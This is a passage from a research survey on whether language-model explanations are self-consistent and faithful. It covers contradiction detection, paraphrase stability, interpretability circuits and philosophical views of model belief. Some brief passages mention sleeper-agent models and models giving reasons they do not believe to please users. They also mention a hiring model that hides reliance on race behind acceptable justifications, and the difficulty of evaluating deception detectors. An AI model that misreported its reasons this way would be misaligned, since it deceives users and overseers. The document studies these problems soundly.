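The sampling baseline can't detect faulty pairs, such as pairs of the ambiguous questions that Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out. If a model reads an ambiguous question one way in the first wording and another way in the second, p could be 0.95 and q 0.05 even though each explanation is correct for its reading.

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the first version of their test because of faults in its design. One instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every grading model look less consistent than it was. The correct choice also always came first, which hid inconsistency because a model that answered "A" every time looked perfectly stable and accurate.

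An edit may also give the model a good reason to change its answer. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate how strongly an edit should affect the answer to a multiple-choice question:

- 0: the meaning stays the same, or the change doesn't affect the reasoning.
- 1: a small change might affect the reasoning, but not enough to remove support for an answer.
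- 2: the change clearly weakens, removes or reverses support for an answer without shifting it to another listed option.
- 3: the change clearly shifts support to another listed option.

The rating depends on both the question and the words. Calling bacon a vegetable instead of a meat changes the meaning a lot, but may not matter to the question. Measures that ignore the question therefore do badly. The distance between the numerical representations of the two texts had almost no correlation with a human annotator's ratings. Gemini 3 Flash, which was given the question and the scale, had a correlation of about 0.89 with those ratings, both for 96 edited questions and for 96 edited chains of thought. Its kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.79 for the questions and 0.80 for the chains of thought. A second annotator, who rated only some of the edits, had kappas of 0.86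 and 0.65 with the first. Ratings in the middle of the scale are the least reliable, since people disagreed mostly about levels 1 and 2, and Gemini sometimes rated a 2 as a 3.

Le and colleagues used Gemini to rate edits from an earlier study, which had inserted a mistake into one step of a model's chain of thought. More than half were weak, with a rating of 0 or 1, and for most models fewer than 10% received a 3. In one example, the chain of thought is about why sandals are unsuitable for snow. The edit describes the snow as warm and sticky, but in the next step, which is unchanged, sandals in snow still make your feet cold and wet. A model that keeps its answer after such an edit may still be using its reasoning. The ratings cover only edits to reasoning, but an unrated set of edited questions could also mix weak and strong changes.

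Le and colleagues use the ratings to measure how often a model changes its answer when it should (after a level 3 edit), which they call responsive self-consistency, and how often it keeps its answer when it should (after a level 0 edit), which they call robust self-consistency. The four models they tested, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were mostly responsive but not very robust, often changing more than 20% of their answers after level 0 edits. Subtracting the rate of change at level 0 from the rate at level 3 gives an overall score, which is zero for a model that always changes its answer and for one that never does.

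The same distinction applies to explanations. A level 3 edit may justify a new explanation, but an opposite explanation after a level 0 edit needs to be accounted for.

Some inputs are so odd that a contradiction on them is weak evidence about ordinary use. Jang and colleagues considered it unfair to blame a model for inconsistency on unnatural inputs, which they defined as those that go against common sense, ignoring typos and small grammatical errors. One contradiction they found came from a generated hypothesis that some young adults were "underdeveloped". NILE, the tested model, accepted this with the explanation "Young adults are seniors", but its explanation for an ordinary hypothesis was that young adults are young. The contradiction is real, but few users would write that hypothesis. The researchers checked 50 generated inputs per model and reduced each model's total in proportion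 to the share they judged unnatural, so the correction depends on a small sample and on their own sense of what is natural.

### Errors in judging contradictions

The early searches used exact matching, which misses contradictions in unexpected wording. When researchers check whether two answers are the same, it also reports false differences, because it counts a synonym as a change. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and attributed much of their apparent sensitivity to prompt wording to rigid scoring. The results varied much less when a language model judged the answers.

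Classifiers trained on natural language inference can also judge whether two explanations contradict each other, with one as the premise and the other as the hypothesis. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) cites earlier evidence that these classifiers work far better on single sentences than on whole documents. They are therefore better suited to the one-line explanations of the older studies than to a long chain of thought.

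Zahweh and colleagues also measured the errors of a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini. They used factual claims and passages rather than explanations, but spotting a contradiction is similar in both cases.

| Texts compared | Flagged pairs that were real contradictions | Real contradictions found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences (SICK) | 95.5% | 94.4% |
| Claims and evidence (FEVER) | 79.4% | 83.1% |
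| Passages with six claims | 81.9% | 84.3% |
| Contradictions found in Wikipedia | not measurable | 67.4% |

Most false alarms on the simple sentences came from pairs in which neither sentence showed whether the other was true. On FEVER, the judge flagged 30.7% of pairs in which the evidence didn't show whether the claim was true, but only 11.3% of pairs in which the evidence supported the claim. This is a serious weakness for judging explanations, since two different reasons for an answer are often logically unrelated.

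In another test, on text from PDF files, the contradictions that the judge missed typically involved a difference of one name or number. The judge identified the difference but classed it as immaterial. A judge that does this could miss a model changing a book's page count to fit its answer. Filtering by confidence wouldn't have helped on the sentence pairs, because the judge reported at least 85% confidence for every pair it flagged.

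In these tests, 43% of the sentence pairs were real contradictions. Contradictions would be much rarer in explanations from a strong model, so a larger share of the judge's flags would be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 pairs of explanations really conflicted, and the judge had the same error rates as on FEVER, it would find about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 159 of the other 980. Only about one flag in ten would be right.

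The sampling baseline partly corrects for the judge's errors. If the same judge also compares repeated responses to a single input, its false alarms raise both rates and largely cancel in the subtraction. Missed contradictions and false alarms still shrink the measured excess. With the FEVER rates, the 81 points in the earlier example would appear as about 54. The cancellation also requires the judge to err equally often on both kinds of comparison. It may not, because responses to different questions tend to differ more in wording.

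Judges also vary widely in how well they detect contradictions. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models contradictory statements about where objects lay on a map and allowed them to report the inconsistency. GPT-4o did so in 15% of cases and o4-mini, a reasoning model, in 99%. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five models trained to follow instructions never detected contradictory premises. Models trained for reasoning did better, but none reached the test's 95% threshold. A judge that is given two explanations and asked directly whether they conflict has an easier task, but these results are a good reason to test it first.

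Researchers also have to choose test items carefully. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) selected its judge from 13 models using sentence pairs on which at least 80 of 100 people had agreed. This gives a dependable answer key but leaves out disputed cases. Even people find some cases hard to judge. In *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023), GPT-4 and humans had to spot reasoning that doesn't support its own answer. GPT-4 scored 52.2% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and humans scored only 66.7%.

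### How often answers change under paraphrase

Paraphrase studies give a rough idea of how unstable answers are. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. They graded each answer as correct or incorrect, with a third grade, "not attempted", for factual questions. They counted a mismatch when the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. The mismatch rate reached 23.3% for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, on one set of mathematical problems. For GPT-4.1, it was 3–5% on mathematics and 9–14% on factual questions.

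Average accuracy hid much of this. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy on the original wordings as on the majority grades. The two disagreed on 23.1% of questions, but it gained as many correct answers as it lost.

Faghih and colleagues also measured how often a model received different grades on at least two wordings of the same question, and this rate reached 47.6%. This measure is more vulnerable to bad paraphrases, because one is enough to create a conflict. If 5% of paraphrases changed the meaning, a set of five would contain at least one of them 23% of the time. To limit such errors, the researchers checked each paraphrase with a language model and an inference classifier, and human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement. The models answered without random sampling, so nearly tied choices may account for some of the changes.

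*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar range for multiple-choice questions. On average, models gave two or more different answers to 15–30% of questions when the wording varied.

A small study of moral judgments found much more stability. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model gave both scenarios in a pair the same verdict for at least nine of the ten pairs, both with and without extended reasoning. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

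These results conflict less than they seem to. The 23% is the highest figure among 13 models, many of them small, and GPT-4.1's rates of 3% to 14% overlap with Madur's 0% to 10%. The tasks also differ. A model that has only partly learned an obscure fact may give it under one wording and not another, whereas in the moral scenarios the models chose between two verdicts, and all five agreed on most of the full set of 100. The number of wordings matters too, because each extra paraphrase is another chance for the answer to change.

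None of these figures measures how often models give contradictory reasons. Faghih and colleagues graded the answers, so a model would count as consistent even if it reached the same correct answer from incompatible facts, as GPT-4o did with the dates of Zhao E's death. Madur collected two or three sentences of reasoning with each verdict but compared only the verdicts across paraphrases.

Madur's repeated responses suggest that reasons vary more than answers. Each model judged every scenario three times and named the ethical framework it was using, such as utilitarian or deontological. Depending on the model and setting, the verdict varied across the three responses on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the framework on 4 to 22. These aren't counts of contradictions, because two frameworks can support the same verdict without contradicting each other. But researchers who study reasons must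 still measure how much the reasons vary on a single input, because they can't assume that reasons vary only as much as answers do.

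## Does a contradiction prove that an explanation is false?

If two explanations still contradict each other after noise, badly built questions and judging errors have been ruled out, at least one makes a false claim about its subject. That explanation may still be faithful to the model's reasoning. For example, "There is no dog in the image" is false if the picture shows a dog, but it accurately describes why a model that failed to detect the dog answered no.

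### Three diagnoses of one contradiction

Camburu and colleagues conclude that when two explanations contradict each other, at least one explanation misdescribes how the model decided, the model decided in a faulty way on at least one input, or both. If both explanations accurately described how the model decided, and the model relied only on true beliefs about the picture, both explanations would be true, which is impossible.

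The table applies this to a picture of a poodle. The second diagnosis is an example from Camburu and colleagues, and the operative causes in the other two are invented.

| Diagnosis | Question | Answer | Stated reason | Operative cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound process, one false report | Is there an animal? | Yes | There is a dog | The model detected a dog |
| | Can you see a Husky? | No | There is no dog | The model detected a dog of another breed |
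| Faulty process, two true reports | Is there an animal? | Yes | There is a dog | The model detected a dog |
| | Can you see a Husky? | No | There is no dog | The model failed to detect the dog |
| Faulty process, one false report | Is there an animal? | Yes | There is a dog | The model detected a dog |
| | Can you see a Husky? | No | There is no dog | The model tends to answer no when a question begins "Can you see" |

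All three diagnoses fit the same answers and stated reasons, so rereading the output can't show which is right. Camburu and colleagues add that the right diagnosis may vary from pair to pair, and they did not investigate which applied to the pairs they found.

The tested model's labels depended only on its explanations, so the sentence "Snowboarding is not done outside" was a cause of the label that followed it. That makes it hard to call the sentence a misreport. The fault lay in whatever made the model write opposite sentences about snowboarding for two similar hypotheses. General-purpose language models can give answers that don't depend on their explanations, so their explanations may still be false reports of how they reached those answers.

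### Does faithfulness require consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. For example, a model might have memorised that one novel is longer than another, but cite both page counts whenever someone asks. Its explanations would be consistent even though the page counts played no part in its answers. Parcalabescu and Frank also mention "sleeper agents", models that researchers have trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The output of such a model can be consistent even when the process that produces it is very different from what the output suggests.

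The claim that consistency is necessary needs an extra premise. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Both explanations accurately describe the process behind their answers.
2. The process relied on the same reasons for both inputs.
3. Therefore the two explanations don't contradict each other.

A contradiction shows that the conclusion is false, so at least one premise must be false. We can infer that an explanation is unfaithful only if we already accept the second premise. In Camburu and colleagues' dog example, the second premise is the false one.

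The second premise is a version of the assumption about similar inputs that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many faithfulness tests. If the assumption holds, an explanation method that explains similar inputs and outputs differently is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg list the assumption without endorsing it, and note that it is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it, since a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves allow that a model could use the same parameters when it gives contradictory answers, so they don't assume that output and inner process always change together.

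Researchers can test the second premise by tracing circuits, groups of internal components that together carry out a task. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Alan Sun, 2025) defines circuit stability as a model's ability to apply a consistent reasoning process across inputs. With this approach, researchers measure stability in each model.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that a model can use different circuits for very similar inputs. In their main task, models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went home, and Tom gave the keys to" with the right name. The circuit depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and on minor changes of wording in Pythia, another small model. The same components often took part but received different signals,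 which corresponded to different ways of finding the name.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a circuit traced on one variant of a task often failed to account for the model's behaviour on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit accounted for behaviour on the other variant. There were no such pairs among the arithmetic variants, so a change of wording doesn't always bring in a new mechanism.

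These results mean we can't safely assume the second premise for reversed questions, which also change the order of two names. But they don't refute it, because two mechanisms can rely on the same reason, just as two people can add a column of figures from opposite ends.

There is also evidence of the opposite pattern, in which the outputs conflict but the underlying judgement stays stable. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B rated two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5 for similarity, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A 3 doesn't strictly contradict a "No", but the two answers fit together badly. The researchers traced one circuit for ratings and another for labels such as "yes" and "no" in five open models, across five tasks.

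The two circuits shared a core in the middle and later layers, while separate branches near the end turned the core's result into a rating or a label. On a test of grammatical judgement, for example, Feldhus and colleagues analysed 17 of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three belonged to the core, nine were used only for ratings and five only for labels. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency arises mainly in the final branches.

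They compared answers, not explanations. But if a similarly fragile stage turns a stable judgement into a written reason, explanations could contradict each other because a sound process was reported falsely. The case also shows that what counts as "the same process" depends on whether we include the final branches, which also helped to produce the answer.

### Can a test of outputs measure faithfulness?

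Parcalabescu and Frank go further and argue that no existing test of written explanations measures faithfulness, which depends on how an explanation relates to the process inside the model. The tests edit an input or a chain of thought and compare outputs, which in their view measures only self-consistency. A verdict of "faithful" is also temporary, because an edit nobody has tried yet may expose an inconsistency. They compare these tests to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours, and a test of the model's internals to a lie detector.

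As further evidence, they ran eight existing tests on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Results varied widely between tests. On natural language inference, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%. GPT-2 scored 100% on a test that suggests a wrong answer and 0% on one that inserts a mistake into the chain of thought. Neither edit had much effect on its output, and the first test counts that as a pass while the second counts it as a failure. They class their own measure, CC-SHAP, as a consistency measure too. It compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation.

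The disagreement shows that the tests don't all measure one property, though some may still measure part of faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that there is no ground truth to check this against. They also concede that looking inside the model would leave a question open, because nobody has said how much the processes behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

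Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, reply that changing an input does reveal something about the model's reasoning process. If the output changes after an edit, the process depends on the edited part in that context. Researchers can learn this without looking inside the model, then check whether the explanation reflects the dependence.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, has another example that is close to a contradictory pair. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building. For the hypothesis "An older man is outdoors", Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of almost 100%, with the explanation that the man might be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", the model gave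 "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors".

The two explanations contradict each other about what sweeping the ground proves. That contradiction alone wouldn't rule out any of the three diagnoses. But the edit also shows that "greyish" changed the answer, and since the second explanation doesn't mention the word, that explanation is at least incomplete.

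We don't know how the word changed the answer. It may have made an outdoor scene more likely and so strengthened the inference from sweeping, in which case the explanation is true but incomplete. Or it may have changed the answer in some unrelated way, and the explanation is fabricated. Parcalabescu and Frank similarly note that an edit in such tests may shift the model's focus to other parts of the input.

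The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. As Siegel and colleagues maintain, an edit can show that an answer depends on a word, but it can't show how the word led to the answer, which is what Parcalabescu and Frank want to know. Both sides also agree that passing such a test doesn't prove faithfulness. An explanation that repeats the whole input always includes the inserted word, so the 2024 paper measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones.

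The conclusion to draw from a contradictory pair depends on whether the answers changed as well as the explanations. If the answers changed by more than chance, the difference between the inputs helped cause the change, and an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete. If only the explanations changed, as in several of GPT-4o's replies about Zhao E, the pair shows what the explanations depend on but not what the answers depend on.

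Siegel and colleagues also doubt that looking inside a model is automatically safer. They cite a 2022 method that searched internal activity for signs that a model's answer contradicted its own knowledge. Later work found that the method often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues suggest combining both kinds of test. The dispute is still open. Jingyi Sun wrote in a 2026 thesis that it is unclear whether current measures capture faithfulness, consistency of output or something narrower.

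### The same evidence for opposite answers

A single reason can also be suspect if it would support the opposite answer equally well. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 cited a hotel review's heavy use of positive language to explain both why the review was truthful and why it was deceptive. No sentence in one explanation denies a sentence in the other, so a search for contradictory statements would miss the conflict.

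Their measure, called PEX for "prediction-explanation consistency", asks whether an explanation makes the model more or less confident in the answer it is supposed to support. Let q be the question, a the model's answer and e its explanation. The score is

C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(not a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(not a | q)].

The first term measures the model's confidence after it reads the explanation, and the second measures its confidence before. If an explanation raises the probability of "truthful" from 60% to 90%, the score is about 1.8 in natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability from 95% to 90%, the score is about −0.7. Following earlier work on the weight of evidence, Zhao and Daumé call an explanation consistent if its score is above 2. They call it inconsistent if its score is below zero.

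For three open models trained to detect fake hotel and product reviews, the share of explanations with negative scores was 85.6% for Mistral 7B, 75.4% for Llama 2 13B and 61.7% for Yi 1.5 9B.

In the example with a score of −0.7, the model still assigns its original answer a probability of 90%, so these figures don't mean that most explanations favoured the opposite answer. The prompt may also have lowered the scores. The models had learned to judge a review on its own, but for the first term they judged it with an added "Analysis", and this unfamiliar format could have reduced their confidence whatever the analysis contained. Scoring neutral text in place of the explanation would measure this effect. Zhao and Daumé compared three prompt formats and found moderate agreement in how they ranked the explanations, but a format could push every score below zero without changing the ranking.

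They also infer that an inconsistent explanation must be unfaithful, because a faithful one should show why the model chose one answer rather than the other. This again assumes that the model's reasoning is sound and stable. A model could actually treat positive language as a sign of honesty in one review and of deception in another. Explanations that cited positive language in both cases would then be faithful, even though the model's method of detecting fake reviews was poor.

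Zhao and Daumé next trained the models to prefer their higher-scoring explanations. For each review in the training set, they sampled 80 explanations and ranked them by score, then used pairs from the top and bottom of the ranking. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, although Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero.

To check whether the new explanations were also more faithful, they trained "student" models to imitate the original models from 10 or 20 examples with explanations. The students then predicted the original models' answers to new reviews without seeing explanations. Students trained on the new explanations scored 1.5 to 9.7 points higher on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, than those trained on the old ones. The new explanations therefore contained more usable information about the models' answers, but this result, like those of other simulatability tests,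 is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

### How much one contradiction proves

A contradiction can make it more likely that an explanation is unfaithful, but it can't prove it. How much more likely depends on how often contradictions would occur even if the explanations were faithful, and on how the researchers found this one.

Take an illustrative model that, before any test, has a 70% chance of having stable reasons and reporting them truly. Call this the good case. Suppose 2% of randomly chosen pairs would show a contradiction in the good case, because of ambiguous questions and judging errors that slipped through, and 20% otherwise. If one random pair shows a contradiction, the probability of the good case becomes

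(0.70 × 0.02) / (0.70 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.014 / 0.074 ≈ 0.19.

If the pair is consistent, the probability becomes

(0.70 × 0.98) / (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.80) = 0.686 / 0.926 ≈ 0.74.

One contradiction lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.19, while one consistent pair raises it only to 0.74. Consistency on a single pair is weak evidence because it is the usual result in both cases.

The calculation doesn't show which fault is present. Suppose the remaining 30% consists of a 20% chance that the reasons are stable but misreported and a 10% chance that the reports are true but the process is unstable. If both faults produce contradictions at the same rate, one contradiction raises their probabilities to about 54% and 27%. Misreporting is still twice as likely as instability, as it was before the test.

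A contradiction is weaker evidence when researchers have searched for one. Suppose they try n random pairs and report only that they found at least one contradiction. The probability of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ in the good case and 1 − 0.80ⁿ otherwise. With 200 pairs, these probabilities are about 98% and almost exactly 100%, so the researchers were almost certain to find a contradiction either way.

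| Pairs tried | Chance of at least one contradiction, good case | Chance otherwise | Probability of the good case after finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 9 | 17% | 87% | 0.31 |
| 50 | 64% | almost 100% | 0.60 |
| 200 | 98% | almost 100% | 0.70 |

After 200 attempts, the probability is back to its starting value. This quantifies Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint that it is too easy to disprove faithfulness with a counterexample. A published contradiction is therefore weak evidence about a model unless the researchers report how many attempts they made.

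The number of contradictions in those 200 pairs is much more informative. We would expect about 4 in the good case and about 40 in the alternative. Each contradiction divides the odds of the good case by 10, and each consistent pair multiplies them by 0.98 / 0.80 = 1.225. With 10 contradictions, the probability of the good case is above 0.999. With 20, it is below 0.001. The evidence is ambiguous only around 16 or 17 contradictions, where the probability is 0.79 and 0.24 respectively.

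Real results can't be this decisive, because the calculation allows only two contradiction rates and treats the pairs as independent. If a model is confused about dirt bikes, ten pairs about dirt bikes may reveal the same fault ten times. The alternative also leaves out models that give the same false reason every time. Such a model would produce as few contradictions as a truthful one, so no number of consistent pairs could distinguish the two.

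The rates of 2% and 20% also do not apply to an adversarial search, which picks inputs because they are likely to produce a contradiction. Jang and colleagues' old and new rules gave very different success rates on the same model. To use either success rate as evidence about the model's reasons, researchers would need to know how often the same search succeeds on a model whose reasons are stable and accurately reported.

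## Does a model that contradicts itself have stable reasons?

Contradictory explanations can come from a model that misreports a stable process or from one that accurately reports an unstable process, and the two cases can look the same. Telling them apart requires some idea of what a stable reason in a language model would be. Philosophers have mostly asked about beliefs and desires rather than reasons, but their answers apply here because a reason for an answer usually includes a belief. If a model chose "entailment" because a dirt bike is a motorbike, then in some sense it believed that a dirt bike is a motorbike. For the reason to be stable, the model must also believe this when given the other wording. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such a belief, and therefore about what a contradiction shows.

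### Beliefs as the best prediction of behaviour

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, name Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson as the view's best-known defenders. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. The system's internal workings don't matter. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied the view to language models in 2025. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, Goldstein and Lederman's test requires that the attributed beliefs and desires be coherent, fairly simple and good at predicting behaviour, and that we not divide the system into overly small parts to find them.

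For an interpretationist, a contradiction counts against attributing a belief to a model to the extent that the attribution leads to wrong predictions. An observer who credits WT5-base with the belief that dirt bikes are motorbikes will be wrong about its explanation for the reworded hypothesis. One such failure hardly matters if the attribution predicts hundreds of other outputs, but if failures are frequent, there is no belief to attribute. An interpretationist would therefore care more about contradiction rates than about any single pair, and would find simulatability tests especially relevant because they score predictions.

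Goldstein and Levinstein call instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. One of the two replies they suggest is that each conversation creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess in one conversation wants to win and has no interest in the poetry it writes in another. Researchers usually present the two inputs of a contradictory pair in separate conversations, so on this view two agents disagree and neither has contradicted itself. But if the agents had nothing in common, a reason given in one conversation wouldn't help predict answers in another, and Mayne and colleagues found that explanations of one answer do help predict others.

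The other reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, even though its outputs are unstable. If so, it sometimes writes things it doesn't believe, and its contradictory explanations are evidence of lying rather than of missing beliefs. This can be tested where the user has shown a preference, because the explanations should shift towards it. The reply is less useful for reversed comparisons, because a question about which of two novels is longer gives no hint of what the user wants to hear. A yes might please people in general, but models lean towards no on some topics.

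Coding agents seem to strengthen the interpretationist case, because they divide a task into subgoals, run tests and revise plans that fail. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the question open. The user supplies the agent's goals, each session starts without memory of the last, and training, system prompts and user instructions all shape the behaviour without a clear order of priority.

### Beliefs as internal states

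For representationalists, a belief is an internal state that represents something about the world and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a language model's internal states are a better place to look for beliefs than its behaviour. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and edit a model's internal activity far more easily than a person's.

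They propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state separates true claims from false ones on subjects the model should know about.
- Coherence: the state fits together logically and stays the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
- Uniformity: the state works in the same way across different subjects.
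- Use: the model relies on the state when it produces its output.

Coherence requires a model to hold consistent beliefs across near-identical inputs. If it believes "the cup is to the right of the dog", it should believe "the dog is to the left of the cup" equally strongly. But this requirement concerns the model's internal state, which may not have changed when two written explanations contradict each other. In Gemma 3 12B, for example, Feldhus and colleagues traced conflicting ratings and labels mainly to the final stages that turn a shared judgement into words. On the representational account, a written contradiction is therefore a good reason to look inside the model, but it doesn't settle whether the model has stable beliefs.

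Consistent explanations don't settle whether a model has stable reasons either. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a language model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them and justifies its choices. It might rely on race or gender while giving acceptable reasons every time. Its justifications would then all omit the state that drives its recommendations, even if they agreed with one another.

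Probing a model's internal states has its own problems, because an apparent contradiction may come from the probe. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to identify a model's beliefs with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. Someone who trusted them would have mistaken their errors on negated sentences for contradictions in the model's beliefs.

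A stable reason must meet a stricter standard than a stable belief. If a model answers yes because one book has 700 pages, some internal state must represent that page count, stay the same when the question is reversed, and help produce the yes. A model could have a stable belief about the page count but answer from a habit that doesn't use it.

### Doubts about a single subject

Both accounts assume that somebody, or something, holds the beliefs that might conflict. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, question this with a game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it from yes/no answers. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it never had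 one object in mind.

Shanahan and colleagues think a chatbot keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new word narrows the range. They describe this as "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice underneath. On this account, two contradictory explanations are two performances. They can't show that a subject lacks stable reasons or misreports them, because there may be no subject who gave both.

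The researchers acknowledge that the problem in the twenty-questions example is easy to fix, since the chatbot could record its object in hidden notes. A chain of thought can likewise record a model's reasons. Once a model has written that a book has 700 pages, the rest of its reply can build on that number, although a new reply may start with a different one. The researchers also focus on base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't had further training as assistants.

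*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) rejects the reading of Shanahan's earlier warnings as a claim that language models cannot have beliefs. The warnings were about how to use the word "belief", which most naturally applies to creatures that find things out and change what they do. A simple chatbot can't check whether a pot is full of water. Shanahan sees less need for caution as systems gain vision, tools and bodies, so the scepticism applies less to an agent that can look up a page count than to a chatbot that can only recall one.

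Beckmann and Butlin describe a newer view of role-play, in which later training and system prompts shape one default character, the helpful assistant, and the model normally predicts what that character would do. Researchers have found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to such personas. If the same assistant persona answers both questions in a pair, there is again something that can contradict itself.

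Jonathan Birch has argued that successive steps of a model share only the transcript and the weights, which is too little for a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the attention mechanism carries much more forward. By their count, the prediction Llama 3 70B makes at the 101st token of a text draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. These links run within one conversation, whereas two separate conversations share the weights, and perhaps the persona, but neither has access to what the model computed in the other. If Beckmann and Butlin are right, a contradiction within a single conversation is harder to excuse than one between two conversations. Most published pairs come from separate conversations.

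A similar doubt arises in research on deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt sometimes seems to change what a model believes, so a model may contradict what it said in another context and still be honest. They add that, in the worst case, there may be no fact that settles which beliefs to attribute to current models.

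### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief in a claim, can predict its responses to many different questions about that claim.

They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model saw the profile of a real patient from a US health survey, and the claim was that the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the claim was that a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, it read about a survey experiment, and the claim was that the average outcome would be higher in one condition than in the other.

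The model answered 16 prompts about each case. In three, it estimated how likely the claim was, using a number, a five-point scale and a choice of ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain decision, and the other 12 presented four levels of risk in three ways: as a minimum probability for acting, as a bet, and as how much worse one mistake is than the other. A bet that wins r points if the claim is true and loses one point if it is false is worth taking when the claim's probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 20% when r = 4.

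Suppose a model is 25% confident that a player is a werewolf. It should vote against the player if the instructions set a threshold of 20%. It should accept a bet that wins 4 points if the player is a werewolf and loses 1 point otherwise, since the average gain is 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 points. If the bet wins only 2 points, it should decline, since the average gain is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 points. The same 25% confidence explains all three answers, even though they differ.

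Smolin and Wilder write this degree of belief as z, a number between 0 and 1 for each case. For a yes/no decision j, they assume that

log [P(yes) / P(no)] = α_j + β_j log [z / (1 − z)], with β_j > 0.

The constant α_j sets how readily the model outputs yes to that prompt, and β_j sets how strongly the belief affects the decision. A higher z must always make a yes more likely. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any pattern of behaviour, and a good fit would be uninformative. The stated probabilities scatter around z itself.

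The researchers fitted the constants on one set of cases and made predictions for another. They estimated z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, on which guessing scores 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the belief explained 60% to 90% of the variance in their responses. Weaker models scored much lower.

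For the best models, the predictions also held up on kinds of decision and domains that the researchers had not used to fit the constants. For example, constants fitted only on the other two kinds of decision still predicted bets. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference.

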